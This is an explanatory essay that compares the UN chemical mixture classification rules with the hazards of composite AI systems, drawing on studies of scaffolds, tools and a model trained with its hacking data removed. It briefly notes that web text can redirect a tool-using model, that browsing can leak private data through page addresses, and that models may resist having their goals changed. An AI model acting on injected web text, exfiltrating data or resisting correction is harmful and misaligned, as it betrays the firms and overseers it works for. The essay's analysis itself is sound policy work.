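# Classifying the hazards of composite AI systems by the rules for chemical mixtures

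## Chemical hazard classes and the parts of an AI system

The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) sets common criteria for deciding what harm a chemical can do, and provides common labels and data sheets for telling people about it. Previously, the same solvent could be classified as flammable in one country but not in another, and exporters needed specialist staff to keep track of the differences. Governments asked for a single scheme at the Earth Summit of 1992. The first version came out in 2003, and a UN committee has revised it about every two years since. The definitions and figures below come from the 2023 text, which is the tenth revised edition. The eleventh appeared on 12 September 2025, as the consultancy CIRS Group reported in *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*.

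The GHS is not law, but governments can choose provisions from it to write into their own rules, according to *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a companion guide from UNITAR, the UN's training institute. The guide also notes that the system was still not operational in more than 120 countries. American employers and chemical suppliers use *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*, an appendix to the workplace rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which follows the GHS closely.

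Many chemical products are mixtures that nobody has tested as a whole, and much of the GHS deals with classifying them from what is known about similar products or the ingredients. People who build AI systems have a similar problem when they connect a trained model to search, files and email, because the model's developer never tested that combination. It is unclear whether the chemical rules would help them. There seems to be no published scheme that applies the mixture rules to AI, so the comparison is an analogy and may fail at any step.

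### Hazard, risk and who does the classifying

In the GHS, a hazard is a chemical's intrinsic capacity to do harm, such as by poisoning, burning, exploding or corroding. Risk is the likelihood of harm, which also depends on exposure. The United Nations gives the relation as "hazard × exposure = risk", a rule of thumb without units. A bottle of cyanide in a locked cabinet has the same hazard class as an open one on a kitchen table, but the open one poses a greater risk because people are more likely to be exposed to it.

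The GHS classifies chemicals by hazard alone, but a footnote lets classifiers count some factors outside the chemical's own make-up, such as its pressure and temperature, or the flammable gas that some substances give off when they touch water. So a danger that appears only when the chemical meets something common in its surroundings can still be part of the hazard. This matters for AI because much of what a model can do to the world depends on what people have connected it to.

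Unlike a hazard-based scheme, the European Union's AI Act takes a system's use into account when assigning its risk class. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who classified AI systems under the Act, found that they had to understand a system's intended purpose, functions and deployment context before they could settle its risk class. They also had trouble defining "the system" when it was still in development or had several uses. A hazard-based scheme would spare them much of the work of establishing a system's purpose, but they would still have trouble deciding what counts as the system.

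The GHS requires no new tests. A classifier gathers and reviews existing data and compares them with the criteria. For health hazards, any scientifically sound test method is acceptable. The reasons for not requiring tests include cost and animal welfare, since the standard toxicity tests kill animals. The designers also wanted suppliers to be able to classify their own products ("self-classification" in the text). The weakness is that a supplier would usually prefer the milder label. The fixed numerical limits provide some protection, and a supplier who departs from the standard concentration limits should keep the supporting documents ready for review.

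Fixed limits still leave room for judgement. The United Nations says that many hazard classes need an expert to interpret the data. Practitioners in *Self-Service or Not?* found some AI systems straightforward to classify, but many were not. For help, they most often turned to a set of correctly classified examples with the reasons for each step. The GHS has a similar annex that works through a classification.

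### Substances, mixtures and the toxicity scale

A substance is a chemical element or compound, natural or manufactured, along with any additive it needs to stay stable and any impurities left over from production. A mixture is a combination of two or more substances "in which they do not react". If the ingredients react during manufacture and form a new product, the classifier has to start again with that product.

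A hazard class is a kind of harm, such as carcinogenicity or acute toxicity by mouth. The tenth edition has seventeen chapters on physical hazards like explosives and flammable liquids, ten on health hazards, and two on hazards to the environment. Within a class, hazard categories grade severity, with Category 1 the most severe. Categories can't be compared across classes, so a flammable liquid and a poison that are both in Category 2 are not necessarily equally hazardous.

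Acute toxicity has the most explicit numerical scale among the health hazards. It refers to serious harm, in effect death, after a single or short exposure. The usual measure for swallowed chemicals is the LD50, the single dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Where nobody has measured an LD50, the classifier can use an estimate from other evidence. The measured or estimated figure used in the classification is called the acute toxicity estimate (ATE), and a lower ATE means a more toxic chemical.

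| Category | Oral ATE (mg per kg of body weight) | Words on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | more than 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | more than 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | more than 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |

For a rat weighing 250 grams, the upper limit of Category 1 is 1.25 milligrams and the upper limit of Category 4 is 500 milligrams. The GHS also has a Category 5, for chemicals with lethal doses between 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg that might endanger vulnerable people, but countries need not adopt it, and OSHA uses only the first four categories.

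The limits also depend on how the chemical enters the body. Category 1 for skin contact includes ATEs up to 50 mg/kg, so a chemical with an ATE of 40 mg/kg both on the skin and by mouth is in Category 1 for skin contact but Category 2 for swallowing.

### The order of work for a mixture

A supplier with a new cleaning liquid classifies it from a test of the complete liquid, if one exists for the hazard in question. If not, the supplier looks for a similar tested product, such as the same recipe before water was added, and checks whether one of the GHS's bridging principles allows the class to carry over. Each principle describes a situation in which a small change to a tested mixture should leave its hazard about the same or change it in a known direction. Only if bridging isn't possible does the supplier estimate the hazard from the ingredients. For acute toxicity, the supplier uses a formula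 that combines the ingredients' concentrations and ATEs.

This order (whole mixture, then bridging, then ingredients) applies to most health and environmental hazards. For cancer, heritable mutations and harm to reproduction, the supplier normally starts with the ingredients, because the United Nations does not expect there to be reliable data on complete mixtures. Physical hazards have no general third step, and UNITAR assumes that suppliers will test a mixture to see whether it burns or explodes. According to the same guide, any prediction of toxicity is probabilistic, and bridging adds uncertainty.

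### An office assistant, taken apart

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Its example of a model is GPT-5, which processes text, images and audio, and its example of a system is ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The report uses "base model" for the product of the first, most expensive stage of training. For classification, a broader definition is more useful, in which a base model includes any later training but has nothing attached yet, because companies building products usually start from such a model.

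Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI assistant that can read company files, open web pages, run code and send email. An employee asks it to find last year's contract with a printing company, compare it with that company's current price list, and email them about the difference.

The base model takes in text and produces text, so alone it could only draft a letter. The scaffold, which is ordinary software, sends the model the employee's request and a description of the available tools. The model's first output is a request to search the company's files. The scaffold runs the search, and retrieval copies the contract into the model's input. The next output is a request for a web page, and the price list is added to the input in the same way. The model then produces a few lines of code to calculate the difference, the code-execution tool runs them, and the email tool sends the finished message.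 The firm may also have added safeguards, such as a filter on the model's inputs and outputs or a rule that the employee must approve each email before it is sent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes such systems in much the same terms. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), an AI agent system is at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools for taking actions. NIST also asks how security risks vary with the model's capability, the scaffold, the tools and the place of deployment. A mixture rule would have to predict this variation, and NIST was still collecting evidence on it.

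A list of an AI system's parts doesn't show what each part may change or where. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a workshop with about 140 experts in 2025, sorts tools by these limits as well as by their purpose (perceiving, reasoning or acting). Retrieval from the firm's own files is read-only access in a trusted environment. Research on the open web is also read-only, but anyone can put text there. Email changes things outside the system, and how much depends on the settings. One email tool may only save drafts, while another sends anything to anyone. Chemists have names that each identify a single compound, but "email" on an ingredient list would cover both tools. The workshop found that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools.

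### Why nobody can test every combination

If a company can choose one of 10 models and any of 8 optional tools, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of tools, including the set with none, and 2,560 combinations of model and tools. Testing one combination a day would take seven years, and each additional tool would double the number of combinations. If each tool could be absent, read-only or able to make changes, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 sets of tools and 65,610 combinations. Varying the scaffold or the safeguards would add more.

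The figure of 2,560 combinations overstates the difficulty for some firms. A firm that sells one office assistant has only one or a few combinations to test, and most of the 2,560 will never be sold. The number is a much bigger problem for the developer of a model that thousands of other firms build on, and for a regulator who wants comparable labels across all those firms' products. Their position is similar to that of chemical regulators, who also cannot examine every product individually.

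### What corresponds to what

The taxonomy in *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, may be the closest thing AI has to a list of hazard classes. It sorts hazardous content in a system's responses into physical and nonphysical hazards, among others. Its developers state that they did not design it to assess the risk of actual harm, and GHS classes likewise describe hazards rather than risk. But the taxonomy covers only what a system writes, and the office assistant also acts. Some of its hazards also depend on context. A model's ability to produce sexual content may be a wanted feature in one product and a hazard in another, and users of the standard can leave that category out. Countries can also leave out GHS hazard classes, but a chemical's toxicity does not depend on whether they do.

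Frontier safety frameworks set out how a company will manage risk as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Capability thresholds like those in these frameworks could serve as rough categories of severity, but each company writes its own thresholds.

| Chemical term | Possible counterpart in AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Base model | Fair; further training makes a new one |
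| Ingredient | Model, scaffold, tool, retrieval or safeguard | Partial; tools lack standard names |
| Mixture | Composite AI system | Doubtful; the parts change each other's behaviour |
| Hazard class | Kind of harmful output or action | Partial |
| Hazard category | A company's capability thresholds | Weak; no common scale |
| Route of exposure | Chat text, sent email, executed code | Loose |
| Exposure | Users, permissions and surroundings | Partial; overlaps with the tools |
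| ATE | **Empty** | No common unit of potency |
| Concentration | **Empty** | No meaningful share of the whole |

The mixture row is doubtful because the GHS defines a mixture as substances that do not react with each other. Further training changes the model's weights, so it looks like a reaction, and a person classifying the system would treat the result as a new substance. Adding an email tool does not change the weights, so it looks more like mixing. But the tool's output enters the model's input and changes what the model does next, and the GHS definition does not cover ingredients that affect each other in this way.

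A benchmark score is not a suitable entry for the ATE cell because it measures the share of tasks completed on one particular test. Scores of 60% on a hacking benchmark and 60% on a chemistry benchmark are not comparable in the way that two doses in milligrams per kilogram are.

The lack of an AI equivalent to concentration is a more serious gap. A cleaning liquid can be ten per cent acid, but there is no sensible way to measure what percentage of the office assistant is email. One could measure the share of steps or computing time that involves the email tool, but there is no reason to expect either to track the harm. A drink that is one-thousandth poison contains very little poison in each sip, whereas an assistant that sends one email in a thousand steps can still send the whole client list. The ingredient formula for acute toxicity requires a concentration for every ingredient, and some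 of the bridging principles also rely on concentrations, so an AI version of either would need a substitute.

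## Deciding whether to classify the model or the whole system

Chemical suppliers rarely have trouble deciding what to classify. They classify an acid as a substance and a cleaning liquid that contains it as a mixture, and each container carries its own label. For the office assistant, the two obvious things to classify are the base model and the complete system, which usually come from different companies. The model's developer can classify it once for thousands of customers, but each customer would have to classify its own system.

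### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email about an urgent deadline reads like any other email about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model is not given. A developer therefore can't reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

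They say much the same about biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already online, and the harder steps are getting the materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary biology questions, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Even a model that wrote only true statements could supply a disinformation campaign, because an attacker can add the misleading context afterwards.

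The essay is mainly about deliberate or careless misuse, and its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. The essay also allows exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and a model that reproduces copyrighted text from its training data does so on its own.

One reply is that safety is sometimes a model property, because the model is sometimes the best place to put a protection. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they don't regard training models to refuse requests as useless. But the best place for a protection may not be where the hazard comes from. A household can filter its tap water even if the lead comes from a pipe in the street, but whoever classifies the hazard still needs to know that the pipe is the source.

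The argument from context is also weaker against hazard classes than against claims of safety, because the phishing example shows only that a model's abilities don't determine the risk, and GHS classes don't cover risk. The example does raise a different problem for labelling. Any model that writes well can write a good phishing email, so a class for persuasive writing would include nearly every current model, and the label wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

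### Two meanings of "hazard"

Safety engineers have long assessed whole products in their place of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. "Upstream" safety is the work that developers of general-purpose models do before anyone has chosen an application, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network.

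For a downstream engineer, a hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. A base model on a server is not such a situation, so McDermid and colleagues don't count the dangerous capabilities listed in Google DeepMind's safety framework as hazards. The GHS defines a hazard as a capacity to cause harm, which a single component can have. People who disagree about whether a model can be hazardous may therefore only be using the word differently.

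There is also a practical disagreement. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, lets engineers analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the three authors advised on such an analysis for an electric motor. A carmaker might put one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Working through every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A base model has far more possible uses than a motor, and a developer who tried to cover them all would never finish.

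A lethal dose describes what a chemical does inside an animal, so it isn't strictly a property of the chemical alone. Chemicals can still have toxicity classes because laboratories agree on which animals to use and how to give the dose. A base model could have an intrinsic hazard in the same sense if evaluators agreed on a standard scaffold and set of tools. Without that agreement, two laboratories could test the same model and assign it different classes, because the scaffold affects the result.

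### Attaching each risk to a part

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) propose a way to avoid choosing between the model and the system. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* divides an AI deployment into six "entities": the general field of use (such as hiring), the specific use (such as analysing videos of job interviews), the context, the training data, the model and the prompt. The people who know each entity best identify the risks it contributes.

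A model's tendency to make things up, for example, is a property of the model, but how much it matters depends on the use. A false summary of a contract could do much more harm than a false summary of a film review. When a firm uses the model for a new task, it keeps the model's list of risks and assesses only the new use and context.

This is close to chemical practice, although the vocabulary differs. What the IBM researchers call a risk "inherent to the model" is roughly a hazard in the GHS sense, and use and context correspond to exposure. Both approaches also avoid repeated work in a similar way. The manufacturer of an acid classifies it once, and every buyer can rely on that classification.

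But the six entities do not include tools, retrieval or scaffolds. The office assistant's ability to send email would have to go under "context", along with the identity of the staff who use it. The proposal also assumes that a model's risks stay the same when the parts around it change. This is roughly true for made-up facts, though a model will probably make up fewer if the right document is in its input. The assumption works poorly for an assistant that reads web pages, because text that a stranger put on one of those pages can change what the model does next.

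### How EU law divides models from systems

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk classes by their use and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Some of these rules apply to every provider of such models, and others only to the few whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market.

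Independent experts drafted a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that gives model providers one way to show that they comply with the model rules. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

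The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies to models and not to AI systems, but it does not fully separate the two. It asks providers to consider the system's architecture, the other software that people may combine with the model and the computing power available when the model runs. It also defines "model" broadly, so that a single model may have many versions, including ones with different tools or safeguards. When a provider assesses systemic risk, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk. These must include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. When a provider compares two models, however, the word means one version of each.

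The GHS would classify an acid separately from a cleaning liquid made from it, whereas the code treats a model with an email tool and the same model without one as two versions of one model. Grouping them this way may suit a regulator who wants to know everything that could go wrong with a model. It is less useful to a firm that is choosing between the two versions and wants to know how they differ.

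Samwald and colleagues also list possible sources of systemic risk:

| Group in the code | Examples | Nearest term in the GHS |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive hacking, use of tools | Hazard |
| Propensities | Disregard for the law, harmful resistance to having its goals changed | Hazard |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools, human oversight, number of users | Partly hazard, partly exposure |

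In the office assistant, the model's developer supplied the ability to use tools, which counts as a capability, and the firm supplied access to them, which is an affordance. The number of users is a matter of exposure, so a GHS classifier would ignore it. The code can include it because it covers risk, so a hazard scheme could borrow only part of the code's list.

The two sets of EU rules also require companies to share information with each other. The law firm Kennedys notes that signatories commit to giving the EU's AI Office information on request, including what it needs to check a high-risk system that another company has built on their model. They also have to inform the companies that build on their model. This serves some of the same purposes as the data sheet that comes with a chemical ingredient.

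### A substitution test

An assessor could find out whether a hazard comes from the base model by changing one part of the system at a time. The assessor would first replace the model, keeping the tools, scaffold and safeguards the same, and check whether the hazard remains. The assessor would then restore the original model and change the tools.

| After replacing the model | After changing the tools | Where the hazard belongs |
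|---|---|---|
| Gone | Still there | The model |
| Still there | Gone | The tools |
| Gone | Gone | The combination |
| Still there | Still there | Either part is enough by itself, or the cause lies outside both |

The replacement must be able to do the original job. Any hazard will disappear if the new model produces gibberish, and every harmful action will stop if the system has no tools. For the office assistant, the new model must still find the contract and compare the prices, and the new email tool must at least save a draft. Whoever classifies the system must also decide in advance how far the hazard has to drop to count as "gone". In a scheme with categories, that could mean a drop below the mildest category.

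Dangerous knowledge can be a hazard of the model alone or of both the model and its tools. Suppose a chatbot without tools gives usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, while an equally capable model cannot because its developer kept that material out of the training data. The hazard belongs to the first model, since there are no tools to change. If both chatbots have web search, the second may find the instructions online, and the first can still give them after its search tool is removed. Neither replacing the model nor removing search is then enough to eliminate the hazard, because either part can supply the instructions. This will be common if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how much is already online. The hazard from expertise that isn't available on the web would still belong to the model.

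One kind of private data leak comes from the model's training. A model may have memorised somebody's phone number and repeat it to a stranger. This hazard belongs to the model, because a model with different training data won't know the number, and changing the tools won't make the original forget it.

In the other kind, the office assistant finds a client list in the firm's files and emails it to the wrong person. A different model might do this less often but could still do it. The firm can stop this by removing access to the files or limiting the email tool to saving drafts. The hazard therefore comes mainly from the tools, in particular from combining access to private files with a way to send data out. Web browsing can also send data out, because a system can put private data in the address of a page it requests. A classifier who tested only the email tool would miss this.

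So "leaks private data" is too broad for a single hazard class, because the buyer of a model can do little about the memorised phone number but a lot about the client list.

Changing the model or removing the email tool does not prevent phishing, because almost any competent model can write the email and an attacker can paste the text into an ordinary mail program. The defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, email scanners and lists of known harmful web addresses, are outside the AI system.

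### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hazard in the weights

Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to providing a real substitution test. The Beijing company Moonshot released it on 23 October 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights (the numbers set by training) and run or modify the model. In its Kimi launch post, Moonshot describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training.

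Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as this later training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company attributed the ability to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

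It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained on the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

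The tasks were the same for both versions of K3.1 Pro, and presumably the scaffold and tools were too, so the difference of 9.5 percentage points must come from the weights. That supports the claim that a hazard can belong to a model. The difference is small, though. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that succeeds four times out of five is still useful to an attacker.

The comparison with K3 is stronger evidence. Further training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data included, and by about a sixth less with it removed. The rest of the rise probably came from the model getting better at programming in general. If so, there is no separate hacking ingredient that a developer could list or remove, and removing the remaining hazard would mean making the model worse at writing software.

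None of this makes the weights hazardous on their own. For the reverse test, Moonshot would have to keep the weights and remove the model's ability to run code. The model could still write an attack for a person to try, but it could no longer see what failed and correct it, so the score would probably fall. The hazard might then belong to the combination under the substitution test. But code execution is free and available to almost every programmer, whereas a model that can exploit the Linux kernel is much harder to get. When both parts are necessary, there is a good case for putting the warning on the scarcer one.

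Moonshot judged the result against other models. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, a competing open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend judging a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. This is a sensible way to decide on a release but a bad way to assign a hazard class. A poison with a lethal dose of 4 mg/kg is in Category 1 no matter how many other poisons are on sale, while a relative class for K3.1 Pro would become milder whenever a competitor published a more dangerous model.

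The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June 2026, and neither model completed the hardest network. Even after Moonshot's cuts, then, K3.1 Pro was level with a leading closed model from a few months earlier. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, and that judgement now needs re-examining.

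### Three definitions and who would do the work

There are at least three things that the hazard class of a composite AI system could describe.

| Definition | What the classifier tests | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The model with text in and text out | The model's developer |
| Worst plausible system | The model with the most dangerous scaffold and tools that someone could realistically add | The model's developer, perhaps with outside evaluators |
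| System as deployed | The product with its actual tools, permissions and safeguards | The firm that assembles the product |

The bare-model definition takes the least work to apply, because each model gets one class and nobody has to argue about tools. It works for memorised phone numbers and illegal images, but it would be too lenient for most other hazards. When nothing is connected to it, the office assistant's model can only draft letters. K3.1 Pro might get a milder class than its exploit score warrants, even though most people who download it will let it run code.

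Testing the worst plausible system avoids that mistake, and Samwald and colleagues already ask for something similar. Under the code, a provider must test a model with at least as much skill as likely misusers would have. It must also test with a scaffold and tools that match those it expects customers to use, including those already used with similar models.

The word "plausible" could put every model in the same class, which would make the class useless, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that the answer to whether someone can misuse a model is always yes. A class can avoid this by stating the conditions under which the misuse is possible. The agencies that tested Kimi K3 in a simulated network attack judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if somebody directed it and gave it initial access to the network, TechInformed reported.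 A model that could attack better-defended networks under the same conditions would get a more severe class.

Developers also have a reason not to test thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that builds the best possible attack system around its own model may find a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to withhold the model or release it knowing of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that third parties lead such tests. The code requires independent evaluators as well as the provider's own, with some exceptions. Even honest testers would have to repeat the work as scaffolds improve, because the worst plausible system built on a model in 2026 may seem weak two years later.

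The deployed system is the closest match to a chemical mixture, and its class would be the most useful to the people who work with the product. Classifying the system would also make the firm with the most control over the tools responsible for the classification. But that firm may have ten employees and know little about the model beyond what its developer has published, and it would need to check the class again whenever it added a tool.

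This definition leaves a large gap for open weights. Moonshot could publish the weights of K3.1 Pro without classifying anything, because other people would assemble the products. Yet only Moonshot could act before the release. AISI notes that once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

Safeguards need their own rule because some change the hazard itself, as an ingredient does, while others only limit exposure, like a locked cabinet around a bottle of cyanide. An output filter that runs on the supplier's servers, where the customer cannot switch it off, changes what the product can do, so the classification should include it. An instruction telling staff to check their emails before sending them only limits exposure, so the classification should leave it out. It should also leave out a filter that comes with downloadable weights, since anyone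 can delete it.

The GHS classifies both substances and mixtures, and an AI scheme could likewise classify both the base model and the complete system. The complete system would be classified and labelled as deployed. The developer would classify the base model by testing it with a fixed, published set of tools that represents the worst plausible system, and would give customers the class and the test results. Moonshot would then have had to classify K3.1 Pro before publishing it. The firm with the office assistant could start from the model's class but could not just copy it. Its own system might be less hazardous than the worst case, if the assistant can only save drafts, or hazardous in a way that the developer never tested, if it can send the client list to anyone.

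## Testing the whole system first

If the firm with the office assistant followed the chemical rules, it would first test the complete product. Under the GHS, test results for the whole mixture take precedence over all other evidence for most hazards, but not for cancer, heritable mutations or harm to reproduction.

### Why a test of the complete mixture decides

The United Nations text states that when test data exist for a complete mixture, its classification "will always be based on that data". Suppose the ingredient formula gives a cleaning liquid an oral ATE of 400 mg/kg, which is Category 4, but a valid test of the liquid gives 250 mg/kg. The liquid is then in Category 3. If the test had given 2,500 mg/kg instead, an American supplier could leave the acute toxicity warning off the label, despite the formula's result.

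Testing the whole mixture avoids the assumptions a calculation needs about how the ingredients affect each other. One ingredient might carry another through the skin or neutralise it, and the animals' response includes that effect even if whoever classifies the mixture doesn't understand the mechanism. This advantage should be greater for AI systems, since a tool's output changes what the model does next and nobody has a reliable formula for the result.

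The rule depends on the quality of the test. The United Nations wants tests run under standardised conditions, so that a second laboratory would get the same result with the same substance. For allergies, OSHA also requires classifiers who use data on a mixture to check that the dose did not make the result inconclusive. If the animals received very little of the allergen, the absence of a rash is weak evidence that the mixture doesn't cause allergies.

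### The exception for cancer, mutations and reproduction

For these three classes, the supplier starts by classifying the mixture from its ingredients. Under the OSHA rules, a mixture that contains at least 0.1% of a Category 1 carcinogen is normally classified as one too. A test of the whole mixture can change that classification only case by case, and the supplier must show that the result is conclusive, given the dose, duration, observations and statistical analysis, including the test's sensitivity. Few suppliers do this, and slides from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) describe classification from ingredients as generally the only approach for these hazards.

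The reason is mostly statistical. An American test rule, reproduced by the compliance firm J. J. Keller, requires at least 100 rodents at each dose and another 100 that receive none. The highest dose is usually the "maximum tolerated dose", roughly the most the animals can take for most of their lives without serious poisoning. According to a 1993 report from National Academies Press, the lowest dose is typically between a tenth and a half of that, and the test provides little information about doses much below half the maximum.

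Suppose an ingredient gives tumours to 30 of 100 rats at the highest dose, and a cleaning liquid contains 0.1% of it. Rats that swallow the same weight of the liquid get a thousandth of the ingredient. If tumours fall in proportion to the dose, the ingredient will cause them in 0.03% of rats, so a test on 100 rats has only a 3% chance of producing even one case. The same rate in a million people would mean 300 cancers. The testers can't feed the rats a thousand times more liquid, because the rest of it would kill them. They could use more rats, but National Academies Press judged that this would probably be too expensive even if the top dose were cut only to a third of the maximum.

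Tumours also take a long time to appear. Under the rule that J. J. Keller reproduces, at least a quarter of the rats in each group should still be alive after 24 months. A manufacturer that changes its recipe every year would stop selling the tested version before the test ended.

European law treats positive and negative test results differently. The rule for carcinogens in REACH Online's *Classification criteria for mixtures* allows data on the mixture when they demonstrate effects that the ingredient data had not established, and the rule for mutagens has the same wording. So a test of the whole mixture can add a hazard, but the wording offers no obvious way for a negative test to remove one. OSHA's version has no such condition, and a conclusive negative result might lower the classification. That result would be hard to get, though, because ruling out an effect takes more animals than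 showing one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) extended the ingredients-first approach to chemicals that interfere with hormones, and to those that persist in the environment, build up in living things or spread easily, on the grounds that current science can't assess these properties well from data on a mixture. This approach can be too strict for plant extracts, because some constituents are hazardous in isolation but the hazard might not appear in the whole extract. The regulation therefore exempts plant extracts from certain rules while the European Union reviews the matter.

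### One model in three scaffolds

AI evaluators have usually tested models with a single scaffold, or with none. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the choice of scaffold changes the result. GAIA's tasks for general assistants involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, much like the work of the office assistant. Starace tested five models in each of three scaffolds on 53 easier and 86 harder tasks, with three attempts at each task. Of the 6,255 runs, 5,907 finished.

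The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. A second scaffold gives the same model three roles, in which it plans the work, carries it out and rates the progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then follows it. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs affected by a software fault.

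| Model | Gap on easier tasks (percentage points) | Gap on harder tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold. If a hazard category began at 70%, the model would fall outside it in ReAct but inside it in the three-role scaffold.

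The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the scaffold. ReAct came with a web browser, whereas the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the gap may partly reflect the tools. Many runs are also missing because faulty data from Anthropic's service stopped them, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds. When Starace counts those runs as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points.

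The comparison is cleaner for Gemini, because all its runs finished. On the harder tasks it scored 86.0% when it planned everything first and 75.2% with the three roles, using the same tools. The uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap, so some of the 10.8-point difference may be chance. On the easier tasks, Haiku did clearly better with the three roles than when it had to plan everything first. So how a scaffold organises the work seems to matter even when the tools are the same, though perhaps by 10 or 20 points rather than 28.

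Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's three models fit the prediction on the easier tasks but not on the harder ones, where the strongest had the largest gap. GPT-5.5 was steady on both. A developer therefore can't assume its next model will need fewer whole-system tests.

A scaffold also changes how many tool calls a system makes. On the harder tasks, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, and the plan-first scaffold made 6.4. Most of GAIA's tool calls only look something up, but for an assistant that can send email, each extra call is another chance to do something irreversible. A scaffold that scores worse on the tasks could therefore still be more hazardous.

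### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

Starace did not test the models without a scaffold because GAIA's tasks need tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the safety of models with and without scaffolds. Six models, in their February 2026 versions, answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The four benchmarks covered social bias, popular misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. This produced 60,112 scored answers.

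Without a scaffold, 75.9% of the answers counted as safe. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. Gringras had decided before collecting the data that a difference within 2 points would count as equivalent, and both scaffolds met that standard. With the third scaffold, map-reduce, the share of safe answers fell about 7.3 points to 68.6%.

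Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate "worker" call to the model, and combines the replies. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice, and the splitting usually dropped the answer options, so the workers were answering open questions, although the final step had the options again. Gringras reran 200 of the questions on five models and gave every worker the options. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of the score they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered none. Much of the fall in the score thus came from the format of the test. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the extra instruction.

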